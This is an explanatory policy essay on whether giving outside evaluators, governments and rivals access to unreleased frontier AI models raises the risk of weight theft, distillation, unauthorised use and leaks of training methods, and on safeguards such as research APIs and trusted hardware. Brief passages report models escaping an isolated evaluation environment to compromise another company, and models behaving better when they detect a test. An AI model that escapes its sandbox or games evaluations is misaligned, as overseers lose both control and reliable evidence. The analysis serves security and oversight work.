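# Does widening access to unreleased frontier AI models raise the risk of weight theft and leaks?

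## What access to an unreleased model means, and what can be stolen or leaked

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Developers do not usually offer a new one to the public straight away. Until they do, the model is unreleased, and only the developer's own staff and perhaps a few chosen partners can use and test it. Governments, independent auditors and others want access during that time. The usual security objection is that each party the developer admits gives spies and disloyal insiders another way in. The strength of that objection depends on what the new parties can access and what an attacker could take through them.

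### The weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and the finished weights hold nearly everything the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model costs very little by comparison, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). A thief with the file therefore avoids almost all the expense. The thief still needs enough computing power to run the model, and also needs its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, though RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer this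 from the weights.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log queries, block some of them, suspend a user or switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on the highest grade of data-centre security, adds in *Security* (2025) that a thief can also strip out the safety training the developer added before release. The thief can also pass the file on, after which no court order can recover every copy. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked" already.

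Developers hold new models back partly to protect this investment and partly because of what the models can do. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) credit restricted release with limiting the spread of "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve both harmful and harmless work. Developers also need time for testing, which can go wrong. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with that case and then discusses dangerous-capability evaluations, which assess what a model could enable a particular person, or the model itself, to accomplish. Developers and governments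 would both rather know this before the public has the model.

### Who wants access

Government agencies want to know early whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI. Auditors and private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, also check a developer's safety claims and are less exposed to its commercial pressures. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving such evaluators sufficient access, information and time.

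Rival laboratories are considered for access because they employ many of the people best able to test a frontier model, and because no single firm has a private advantage from a model that several firms can use. Selected customers use a model for real work, which brings in money and reveals faults that tests miss.

The risk varies among these parties. Hurel and colleagues analyze only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not regulators. Their conclusions may not apply to a rival laboratory, which has the staff and chips to exploit whatever it learns and an obvious motive to do so.

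### How deep the access goes

The shallowest form of access, called black-box access, means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. Arrangements under that name vary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes the use of a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, as well as the raw text of the model's reasoning and the ability to switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. A member of the public with an ordinary account gets none of these. An evaluator who gets them can use a more dangerous system than the product the developer eventually sells, even without seeing the model's internals.

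Grey-box access gives outsiders some access to the model's internals. They may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word, or may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. White-box access lets them work with all of the internals. They can read and alter activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. They can also use gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the result, and retrain the model towards an objective they have written.

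Apollo Research (2026) points to "evaluation awareness" as a reason evaluators would need such access. This is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave better during the test. If a model can do this, its outputs under test are weak evidence of how it will act later, so an evaluator has reason to look inside it. Apollo Research sells evaluations and so has an interest in the question, but the problem is real for anybody who relies on outputs alone.

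Outsiders can have deep access to a model without the weights leaving the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can use white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or can work on site. The white-box methods they list are operations on the model, such as reading activations or fine-tuning, and do not include downloading the weights. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same scheme but describe its top level as full access to the weights. The difference matters a great deal for theft, because a user can run calculations on the weights through an interface without ever seeing them, but a user who can read out every weight, with no cap on how much data leaves, more or less has a copy.

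An evaluator on the developer's premises may have very deep access while being closely watched. Charnock and colleagues mention escorts, personnel screening and document rooms, which are routine in other inspected industries. The developer controls the machines and can keep phones and laptops out. But a person in the building sees whiteboards and overhears conversations that a remote user would not.

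In a weight transfer, the outside party receives its own copy of the weights and runs the model on its own hardware. The weights are then only as secure as the less careful of the two holders keeps them. RAND calls this on-premises deployment, meaning on the recipient's premises, and treats it as one of five settings in which weights need protection.

Charnock and colleagues bundle depth of access with two other things, how much the developer tells the evaluator and how long the evaluator gets, into three access levels:

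- **AL1** combines black-box access with basic information about the model. An evaluator might, for example, question a helpful-only version and read its reasoning to see whether a failure was a refusal or a real lack of ability.
- **AL2** adds grey-box access and fuller documentation. OpenAI and Anthropic have come close to this with the British and American government institutes, which received classifier scores (the ratings that safety filters give to text) and details of how the safeguards work.
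- **AL3** adds white-box access and comprehensive information, down to internal test transcripts and the make-up of the training data. An evaluator could, for example, fine-tune the model with an objective designed to bring out abilities that it hides. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

All three levels assume at least 20 business days of access. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Apollo Research and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues worked from public information, so private arrangements may go further than their levels suggest. Still, outsiders generally appear to have shallow access for a short time, which is the baseline for the debate over widening access.

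### What an attacker can take

People on both sides of the argument use "theft" or "leaks" to cover at least four different things without distinguishing them. An attacker gets something different from each.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself. The thief can run it indefinitely without monitoring and retrain it for other purposes. But the thief lacks most of what produced it, including the training data, the staff, and the know-how needed to build the next one, so the stolen copy becomes outdated as the developer builds newer models. This is more reassuring to a company worried about its market than to a government worried about the model's use as a weapon.

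Unauthorised use means that someone runs queries on a model without permission, while the weights stay where they are. He may have stolen an evaluator's login, or his own account may still work months after his contract ended; Hurel and colleagues list both routes. Charnock and colleagues raise the case of a malicious evaluator who has permission to test a helpful-only model but uses it to plan a cyberattack. Someone misusing access this way can get whatever help the model will give while the connection lasts, within the developer's usage limits and under its logs. He has no weights to resell or retrain, and the developer can cut him off by closing the account. But he keeps the answers he already has, and a week of stolen queries may be enough for a single attack, even without the weights.

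Distillation means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers in large numbers and training another model on them. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to OpenAI's models. The copier gains some of the original model's abilities with less effort than its developer spent, but doesn't get the model itself and has to supply another model and the computing power to train it.

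Sources classify distillation differently, which causes confusion. Hurel and colleagues count it as model theft, alongside the direct removal of weights, and RAND lists it among the ways of attacking weights. Under that definition, any user who can send enough queries is a potential model thief, so black-box access looks risky. The same user is a much smaller concern if "theft" means obtaining the actual weights. Distillation and weight theft are better treated separately because they require different defences. A developer protects weights by controlling what leaves its servers, and limits distillation by controlling who can query the model and how much.

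Training methods can leak without any model being involved. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, studies the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. According to the report, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, close to a threefold gain each year. A competitor who learns the latest methods can apply them to every later model, but still has to find the chips and data and do the training.

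These secrets are also much harder to contain than weights. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and RAND observes that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A training method may be only a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart says, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which a cap on outgoing data will not stop. An evaluator can leak such secrets unintentionally, particularly at AL3, where the developer explains how it built the model. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who review several companies in turn may carry what they learn from one to the next.

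### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer can resist theft and leaks depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 report sorts protection for weights into five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity, with moderate effort or no particular target |
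| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of a kind that the top states can mount over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations to which they give top priority |

SL3 is the first level on the scale designed to defend against insiders. An evaluator or government official with a valid login is an insider for security purposes, so a developer that has reached only SL2 has no defence designed for the people it would be letting in. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps trying parts of SL4 and some much further behind. That estimate is now well over a year old. When RAND wrote, it judged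 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND's scale covers the security of model weights. RAND expressly excluded the misuse of legitimate interfaces, so a high rating is weak evidence of protection against unauthorised use. The scale also doesn't cover the security of training methods, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate five-level scale. They expect that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on one scale and level 2 on the other.

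### Numbers or depth

The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its report disagreed, among other things, about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks. RAND commented that tighter interfaces, which let people use the weights without being able to copy them, would make the choice much less difficult.

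That dispute concerned people with access to the weights, but most proposals for wider access would give outsiders less than that. The two sides disagree about whether the strict view should apply to these outsiders too. Suppose one developer lets fifty evaluators send prompts to a model on its own servers, and another gives a single trusted partner a copy of the weights. If risk depends on the number of parties with access, the first developer has taken the greater risk, but if it depends on the depth of access and where the weights are stored, the second has taken a far greater one.

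## The case for keeping the circle small

The objection to admitting outsiders starts from the fact that a developer has to guard every route to its model, while an attacker needs only one that works. RAND's 2024 report on model weights makes this case in the most detail. It lists 38 distinct methods that could help someone steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to armed break-ins. RAND included a method only if it found evidence of real use, most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights if an employee takes a bribe or a researcher leaves a spare copy on a badly guarded server.

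### What RAND recommends

RAND mainly recommends giving attackers fewer targets. At SL2, a developer gathers all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, since it cannot protect copies it has lost track of. At SL3, the level designed to stop insiders, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places and researchers cannot freely copy them. RAND also suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to copy them. No outside service has access to the weights. By SL4, the developer has a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected machines that hold them.

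RAND based these benchmarks on rounds of consultation with experts, not on measured breach rates. Co-author Dan Lahav also has a commercial interest in AI security because he is chief executive of the security firm Irregular, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary on the firm's website.

For the people who remain inside the caps, RAND recommends an insider-threat programme in which the developer runs background checks on all employees, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and teaches everyone how to report suspicious behaviour. At least two people must also approve any change to sensitive code, so that one bribed engineer cannot act alone. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Such reporting works poorly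 for outside evaluators, because their colleagues work elsewhere and the developer may never hear what they noticed unless the evaluator's organisation runs its own programme.

RAND is much stricter about weights than about queries. It assumes that the public will use the model through an interface and does not cap how many people may do so. But it adds the condition that, at SL3, a sufficiently capable model should have no separate interface that bypasses the usual monitoring and blocking of dangerous queries. Evaluators who test a helpful-only model with the filters off are using such an interface, and it is hard to see how they could test for dangerous abilities with every dangerous question blocked. A developer could keep the monitoring and lift only the blocking, which would meet half of the condition.

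### What each new party adds

How many attack vectors multiply as more people get access depends on what those people receive. RAND does not sort its vectors this way, but its descriptions support a rough division.

| RAND's category (number of vectors) | New party holds its own copy | New party has remote access only |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws that let an attacker run code (4) | Adds another set of servers to attack | Adds machines that lead to a login, not to the weights |
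| Stolen or guessed credentials (4) | Multiplies | Multiplies |
| Flaws in the access control system itself (4) | Adds another system | Little change |
| Ways around the security system, such as stray copies (3) | Multiplies | Adds any special accounts for outsiders |
| Attacks specific to AI, such as distillation (5) | Adds another set of AI software to attack | Grows with the number of people who can send queries |
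| Eavesdropping, leaked signals and breaches of isolated networks (3) | Adds a site | Little change at the data centre |
| Physical access (7) | Adds a building with the weights in it | Adds offices and laptops without the weights |
| Suppliers (3) | Multiplies | Multiplies |
| Bribery, coercion and planted staff (5) | Multiplies | Multiplies |

The most obvious risk of widening access is credential theft, since each additional person with a login may reuse a password or type it into a fake sign-in page. RAND mentions third-party auditors, whose accounts may give an attacker access to internal networks from which to continue the attack.

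Each new member of staff is another person to bribe or threaten, and RAND thinks this is easier than most people suppose. A recruiter for a foreign intelligence service can hide who he works for. He can pose as a campaigner for openness to someone who thinks the company is too secretive, or pay for a small favour and later use it as blackmail. RAND's examples of opinions a recruiter could exploit include wanting more transparency and wanting slower AI progress, both of which one would expect to find among professional model evaluators.

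Other vectors depend little on the number of remote users. A spy agency that knows of an unpublished flaw in the developer's server software can exploit it whether the model has five outside users or five hundred. RAND associates several such methods with the best-equipped states, including a large stock of unpublished flaws and a backdoor in a widely used encryption standard. Turning away evaluators may do very little to stop such an attacker, because the developer's own staff and machines already offer plenty of ways in.

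### The arithmetic of many parties

Small risks add up across outside parties. Suppose, for illustration, that each party has a 1% chance of a breach in any year, independently of the others. The 1% is an assumption. The true rate would be hard to measure, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

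If p is the chance that one party suffers a breach, it avoids one with probability 1 − p, and n independent parties all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each party has an independent 1% chance of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 39.5% with 50 parties and 70.1% with 120. These are also the chances of weight theft if every party holds a copy of the weights and loses it when breached.

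If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the same parties have remote access, and one breach in 100 lets the attacker reach the weights, each party's yearly chance of causing a theft falls to 0.01%. Together, 120 parties add about 1.2%, a little more than the 1% from one partner with its own copy. Fifty remote evaluators would add about 0.5%. On these assumptions, depth of access matters far more than the number of parties.

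However, there is still a 70.1% chance that an attacker gets into at least one party's systems or accounts, which may be enough for unauthorised use. The 1.2% is little reassurance to anyone who fears that a criminal will use a stolen login to plan an attack. Shorter access would do more to reduce this risk. If each of the 120 parties had a login for four weeks instead of a year, the chance of at least one breach would fall to about 9%, assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time and the developer closes the accounts afterwards.

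The one-in-100 breach figure is also a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. At one in ten, 120 remote parties would add about 11%. The right figure depends heavily on the interface. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights if the code let him run the model with any scoring formula. White-box evaluators want access close to that.

The assumption that breaches are independent fails if parties share suppliers, and evaluators may well rent servers from the same cloud companies and use the same login services. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, which manages logins for other firms. Hackers got in through one of Okta's own vendors and gained access to 366 companies. If the whole 1% risk came from one supplier that all 120 parties used, the chance of at least one breach would be 1%, not 70.1%, but that breach would expose all 120 parties at once.

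If all 120 parties shared one supplier, the risk of weight theft would be lower than if each could be breached separately, because 120 stolen copies do little more harm than one. Unauthorised use and distillation could be worse, since an attacker who breached the supplier could spread queries over 120 accounts and stay under the limit on each. Real parties would carry both their own risks and their suppliers'. A new party that relies on suppliers the developer already uses adds less exposure than one that brings its own.

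Parties also differ in how careful they are. If ten parties each have a 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 9.6%. If one of the ten is careless and has a 20% chance, the total rises to 26.9%, about the same as for 31 careful parties. A developer may therefore gain more from choosing its partners well than from limiting their number.

### Agencies, rivals and auditors

Government agencies generally have the most closely vetted staff, and RAND models its SL4 screening for people near the weights on official American programmes. Agencies also have no competing product to sell, although a state might want a powerful model for its own cyber operations. But foreign spies are already trying to get into these agencies. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. Attackers based in China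 used a login stolen from a subcontractor to take tens of millions of security clearance records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Vetting also failed to stop Ana Montes from spying for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade.

A rival laboratory has its own frontier model to protect, so it already employs a security team and guards its servers. But it also has the strongest motive to exploit what it sees, and it could use what it learns about a training method to build a better model without any spying. It is already an espionage target, and holding a shared model would make it a more valuable one. RAND observes that many organisations select candidates by similar criteria, so a state that has prepared an agent for one employer can place him at another with few adjustments. A developer that shares its model with rivals therefore depends on their hiring as well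 as its own.

Independent auditors have the least reason to misuse a model, because a firm that leaked would soon lose its clients. Their difficulty is mostly that they are small. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger. An evaluation firm with 40 employees would have to make more than half of them security staff. RAND also expects any supplier whose employees or code could reach sensitive material to have security consistent with the developer's own, presumably including its vetting.

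A small firm with weak security is a good place for an attacker to start. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk by the director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, cites the theft of American plans for the F-35 fighter. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies involved and used them to reach others. An auditor that works for several developers is an even more valuable target, because one breach could expose more than one unreleased model.

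Auditors are probably the easiest of the three to make safe. The developer can provide the laptop, the security key and the room, replacing much of the auditor's weak security with its own. It probably can't impose such terms on an intelligence agency. With a rival, the main danger is what its staff learn while they are in the room, which these terms would not prevent.

### Why training methods are harder to guard

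The strict view is most convincing when the secret is a training method. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and ban them from laptops, but it can't confine a method that way, because the method may exist at the same time in code, slides, chat messages and the heads of the people who use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in the later RAND report, list 44 attack vectors for methods. Most carry over from the list for weights, but six are specific to methods, including former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, and drawing secrets out of people in conversation.

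Many of these attacks require little skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who judged several of them feasible even for an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000. These included attacks using exposed passwords, former employees and misconfigured systems, which depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's ability. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence, which covers both deliberate spying and employees who talk too much, as their top concern.

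Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that, as a general rule, the more employees or contractors work with a method, the higher the risk that it leaks. Even the most valuable methods can be easy to leak. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The mechanism is compact enough that someone could have revealed it in a casual conversation at a party.

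Their answer is to divide up the knowledge. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third adds compartments, each with its own authorisation list and confidentiality agreements. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and at the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. An evaluator with AL3 access, which comes with comprehensive information, would need almost the opposite of this separation, and might know more about the whole model than most of the developer's own researchers.

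This is a strong reason to limit what a developer explains to outsiders, but a much weaker reason to limit who may prompt the model, since an evaluator can ask it thousands of questions without being told how the developer trained it. Some methods show in a model's behaviour, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, but those will mostly become visible anyway once the developer releases the model to the public.

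### What stolen weights are worth

Whether weights are worth stealing is disputed. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts several of the usual motives. He argues that a thief would struggle to make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because that takes a great many chips, and a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was not yet public, he expects the developer would release its best model and win the customers back. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but he is not sure the weights would fetch much if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind the frontier.

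Banerjee also does not think the weights would teach a thief much about building the next model, because they reveal the architecture but few of the training methods. He makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, since the thief could ask it what they contain. In a reply, one reader doubted that this would work but said the weights might reveal more than Banerjee allows, because some file formats preserve details of the model's structure and the values of the weights may hold clues to the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

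Banerjee's scepticism mostly concerns models that are already public, and he makes an exception for some unreleased ones. His example is a future model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal it, run it in secret and perhaps overtake the leader. He thinks stealing a model may be less valuable without such a benefit to research.

Even in that example, the thief would need chips to speed up research fivefold, both to run many copies of the model and to carry out the experiments they proposed. The shortage of computing power that rules out a public service would also limit a secret research programme. A state with large data centres would not have this problem, so the same file is worth far more to some thieves than to others.

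The comparison with open models also understates the lead that an unreleased model gives a thief. People usually measure the lag from the release of a frontier model to the release of an open model that matches it. If that lag is three months and the developer holds its new model back for four months before release, someone who steals the model at the start of that period is seven months ahead of anyone relying on open models. The lag can also be longer than average for the ability that matters to the thief, such as finding flaws in software.

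Some thieves would want a model for mass surveillance or weapons development rather than for money or faster research. Banerjee accepts that an attacker could strip out a model's safeguards and use it in these ways, which would take far fewer chips than running a public service. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Palisade's director says that his group spent a few hundred dollars removing the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model that was modest even for its time. He adds that people who would steal a powerful model are unlikely to use it very carefully.

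A theft would not have to be very profitable to be worth attempting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a scale from RAND's first report, on which a standard operation by a leading cyber power costs up to $10 million. A buyer who paid a tenth of Banerjee's $100 million would cover that cost.

A developer cannot get back a stolen copy of a model's weights, but the copy loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally good model. The worst time to lose the weights is therefore in the months before release, when governments and auditors most want to test the model. During those months, a developer has good reason to refuse to share copies and to say little about how it trained the model. The case against letting outsiders query the model remotely under supervision is weaker, and rests mainly on the risk of unauthorised use.

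## The case for widening access while the weights stay in one place

People who favour wider access can accept most of RAND's advice about copies of the weights, because they want outsiders to use an unreleased model without receiving its weights. This works only if an interface can give outsiders the access they need while protecting the weights, which is fairly easy for an evaluator who sends prompts and much harder for one who needs to examine the model's internals.

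### From structured access to research interfaces

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the idea in detail. A trained model is both a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that they can run to do useful work. Anyone who receives the file gets both, while someone who uses the model through an interface gets only the functions the developer makes available.

Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same result by publishing some of the information and withholding the rest. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that they feared would give offensive replies. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. A developer also cannot take back information once it has shared it. Through an interface, the developer can set different rules for different users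 and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

He also considered protecting a copy on the user's own hardware, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model works only with a secret key. He thought this "an uphill struggle", because a developer has little control over software on somebody else's computer.

One criticism of structured access is that it leaves developers to decide who may study their models. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could make those decisions instead. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) likewise recommends that policymakers create an access programme with an independent mediator.

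Most of Shevlane's examples concern ordinary customers, but safety researchers need more access. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, suggests giving them special logins with deeper access. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to work out what such a login should offer, and proposed "research APIs" in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, so a researcher can automate thousands of queries. The proposed APIs would show log-probabilities, allow fine-tuning, keep older versions of a model available and offer families of related models for comparison. Only more trusted researchers would get the more sensitive functions, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, and each project would get only the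 access it needed.

Bucknall and Trager left reading and changing model internals out of this list, because the internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were still immature. They concede that greater access "necessarily increases the attack surface", for example through flaws in the API. They suggest that a developer could run the research API as a separate service with tighter security than the commercial one. That seems sensible, provided the separate service has the same monitoring. Without it, the research API would be the kind of bypass that RAND tells developers to close.

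By 2026 the proposals had become more ambitious. Charnock and colleagues were willing to open even white-box tools through an API. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, calls for "model access parity", meaning that outside safety researchers and auditors could do almost as much with a model as a laboratory's employees can. Under RAND's caps, most employees could not copy the weights either, so parity with an ordinary employee would not require giving outsiders a copy.

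OpenAI has built something similar for cybersecurity. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, vets security researchers and lets them use more permissive models for defensive work. Hurel and colleagues point out that the programme does not cover other kinds of evaluation, and that decisions about access elsewhere remain ad hoc.

### One evaluator's session

The controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend can be combined in a single session. Suppose a small firm has agreed to test whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks.

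Before granting access, the developer assesses the firm's security and screens the evaluator who will do the work. The contract sets the purpose and end date of the tests, and requires the firm to report any breach and destroy its data afterwards. It should also specify what the model is allowed to connect to. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributed ambiguities in tests where models had internet access to incomplete agreement on procedures and safeguards.

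The evaluator then logs in with a password and a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into her laptop. The developer's website sends the key a challenge, and the key produces a response using a secret that never leaves the device. The response works only for the website's real address, so a spy who lures her to a fake sign-in page may collect her password but cannot get a usable response from the key. This defeats one of the easiest attacks on an outside party. It does not help if malicious software already controls her laptop, because the software can wait until she has logged in and then send its own queries. The developer therefore has good reason to supply the laptop too.

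Her account gives her only the access this test requires, a practice security specialists call least privilege. She can query a helpful-only version of one model, up to a daily limit, but she cannot fine-tune it, use other models or reach the developer's internal network. Someone who steals the account gets the same limited permissions.

When a user sends a prompt, it goes to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back text. The weights stay on those servers. To copy the full weights, an attacker would have to break through the interface into the servers, which is much harder than stealing a login.

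The servers log each query, and software or staff look for anything unusual, such as a connection from a new country or a sudden jump in volume. Reviewing the content is harder because the evaluator's job is to ask for help with network attacks, so a criminal who used her account to plan a real one might look much like her. An agreed test plan to compare the queries against would help reviewers, but a plan detailed enough to be useful would also reveal the tests to the developer.

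The account stops working automatically on the agreed date. By the breach arithmetic given earlier, short access considerably lowers the risk of unauthorised use. But the evaluator still has her transcripts, which may contain working attack code. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to have rules for storing, sending and retaining them. A thief who only wants dangerous answers may find the file server at the evaluator's firm an easier target than the developer's.

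These safeguards take staff time and money. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may have few people who know how to run them, and that those people may be busy. They suggest a dedicated liaison for each evaluation and common standards, so that developers and evaluators do not negotiate every arrangement from scratch. The extra work is a real burden on the developer, but it does not make the model easier to steal.

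### Sending the code to the weights

Evaluators who can only prompt a model and read its answers cannot directly observe what happens inside it. Some evaluators need to, and they usually do so with the weights on a machine they control. Shevlane suggested that the researcher instead upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results.

The researcher has to write that tool without seeing the model, which is awkward. Bucknall and Trager describe a solution from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. The developer supplies a mock version of the system, made of fake parts that code can interact with as if they were real. The researcher writes and debugs the tool on the mock version, then submits it to run remotely on the real model.

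The developer would check the evaluator's program for anything that tries to copy weights, then run it on an isolated machine with no internet connection. A filter would then compare the output with what both sides had agreed could leave, such as a score for each prompt or a summary graph, and only approved results would reach the evaluator. She could use the model's full internals in her calculations without receiving a copy of them.

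Analysing a model's activations where the weights are kept can greatly reduce the amount of data that leaves. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an evaluator wants to know whether a model's activations differ when it lies, and tests 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each. If the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the raw activations come to a terabyte. If her program analyses them on the spot and returns one four-byte score per prompt, the output is four kilobytes. Even if she rigged the program to fill all four kilobytes with stolen weights, she would get about a billionth of a four-terabyte model.

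A small output gives less protection to small secrets, since four kilobytes could easily hold the number and size of the model's layers. Researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about whether such details could stay hidden. One tentatively thought an interface could let people map what different parts of a model do without showing them the underlying numbers. Another said any such arrangement would necessarily reveal a lot about the architecture. The second researcher is probably right about detailed work, since it is hard to study a component without knowing it exists. But architecture is a training secret, not a working copy of the model, and a confidentiality agreement is a reasonable, if imperfect, protection for it.

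A developer that approves every result before release can hold back an embarrassing one by calling it sensitive. The developer and the researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the format of the results in advance and having software enforce it. They could also let a neutral body decide what to release. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a trusted third party could act as an intermediary between developers and researchers, though they warn that this might raise barriers to entry or strengthen the leading companies.

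### What trusted hardware can prove

In both arrangements, the work runs on the developer's machines, so the evaluator has to trust the developer's account of what is running. The developer also has to trust every administrator who controls those machines. Trusted execution environments can reduce the need for both kinds of trust.

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt data before working on it, and anyone with full control of the machine can then read it. A trusted execution environment prevents most of this exposure. The processor sets aside a protected area whose contents are unreadable to the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and to the people who administer it. Confidential inference means running a model inside such an area, so that the weights, prompts and answers are readable only there.

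The protection depends on a step called attestation, which proves to someone far away what software is running. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate server.
2. The machine loads the software that will run the model into the protected area, and the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
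3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key tied to that individual chip, which the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If both are right, it releases the decryption key into the protected area.
5. The evaluator makes the same check from her own computer, then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

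If an administrator swaps in a program that saves the weights to disk, the fingerprint changes and the key server does not release the key. The evaluator's own check fails if the developer swaps in a program that secretly records her questions. Her check matters because a developer that sees the tests could train the model to pass them.

But the two sides may want different things from the software. A developer that cannot read an evaluator's prompts cannot see when a thief is using the evaluator's account. They could agree on a program that counts queries and flags suspicious ones without storing the full text, or one that seals the log until both sides consent to open it. The hardware can enforce such a compromise, but the two sides have to negotiate it themselves.

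Attestation proves which program is running, and somebody still has to read the program to know whether it is safe. An approved program with a bug that leaks weights would pass every check. Each party therefore has to go on trusting several others:

| Party | Whom it no longer has to trust so much | Whom it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Administrators of the machine, including its own staff or a cloud company's | The chip maker, the people who reviewed the software, and whoever has physical possession of the machine |
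| Evaluator | The developer, on what software is running and who can read the tests | The chip maker, the people who reviewed the software, and the developer on whether this is the model it will release |

A fingerprint of the weights could partly solve the last problem. The developer could commit to the fingerprint during the tests, and an auditor could compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a mismatch would not by itself prove bad faith.

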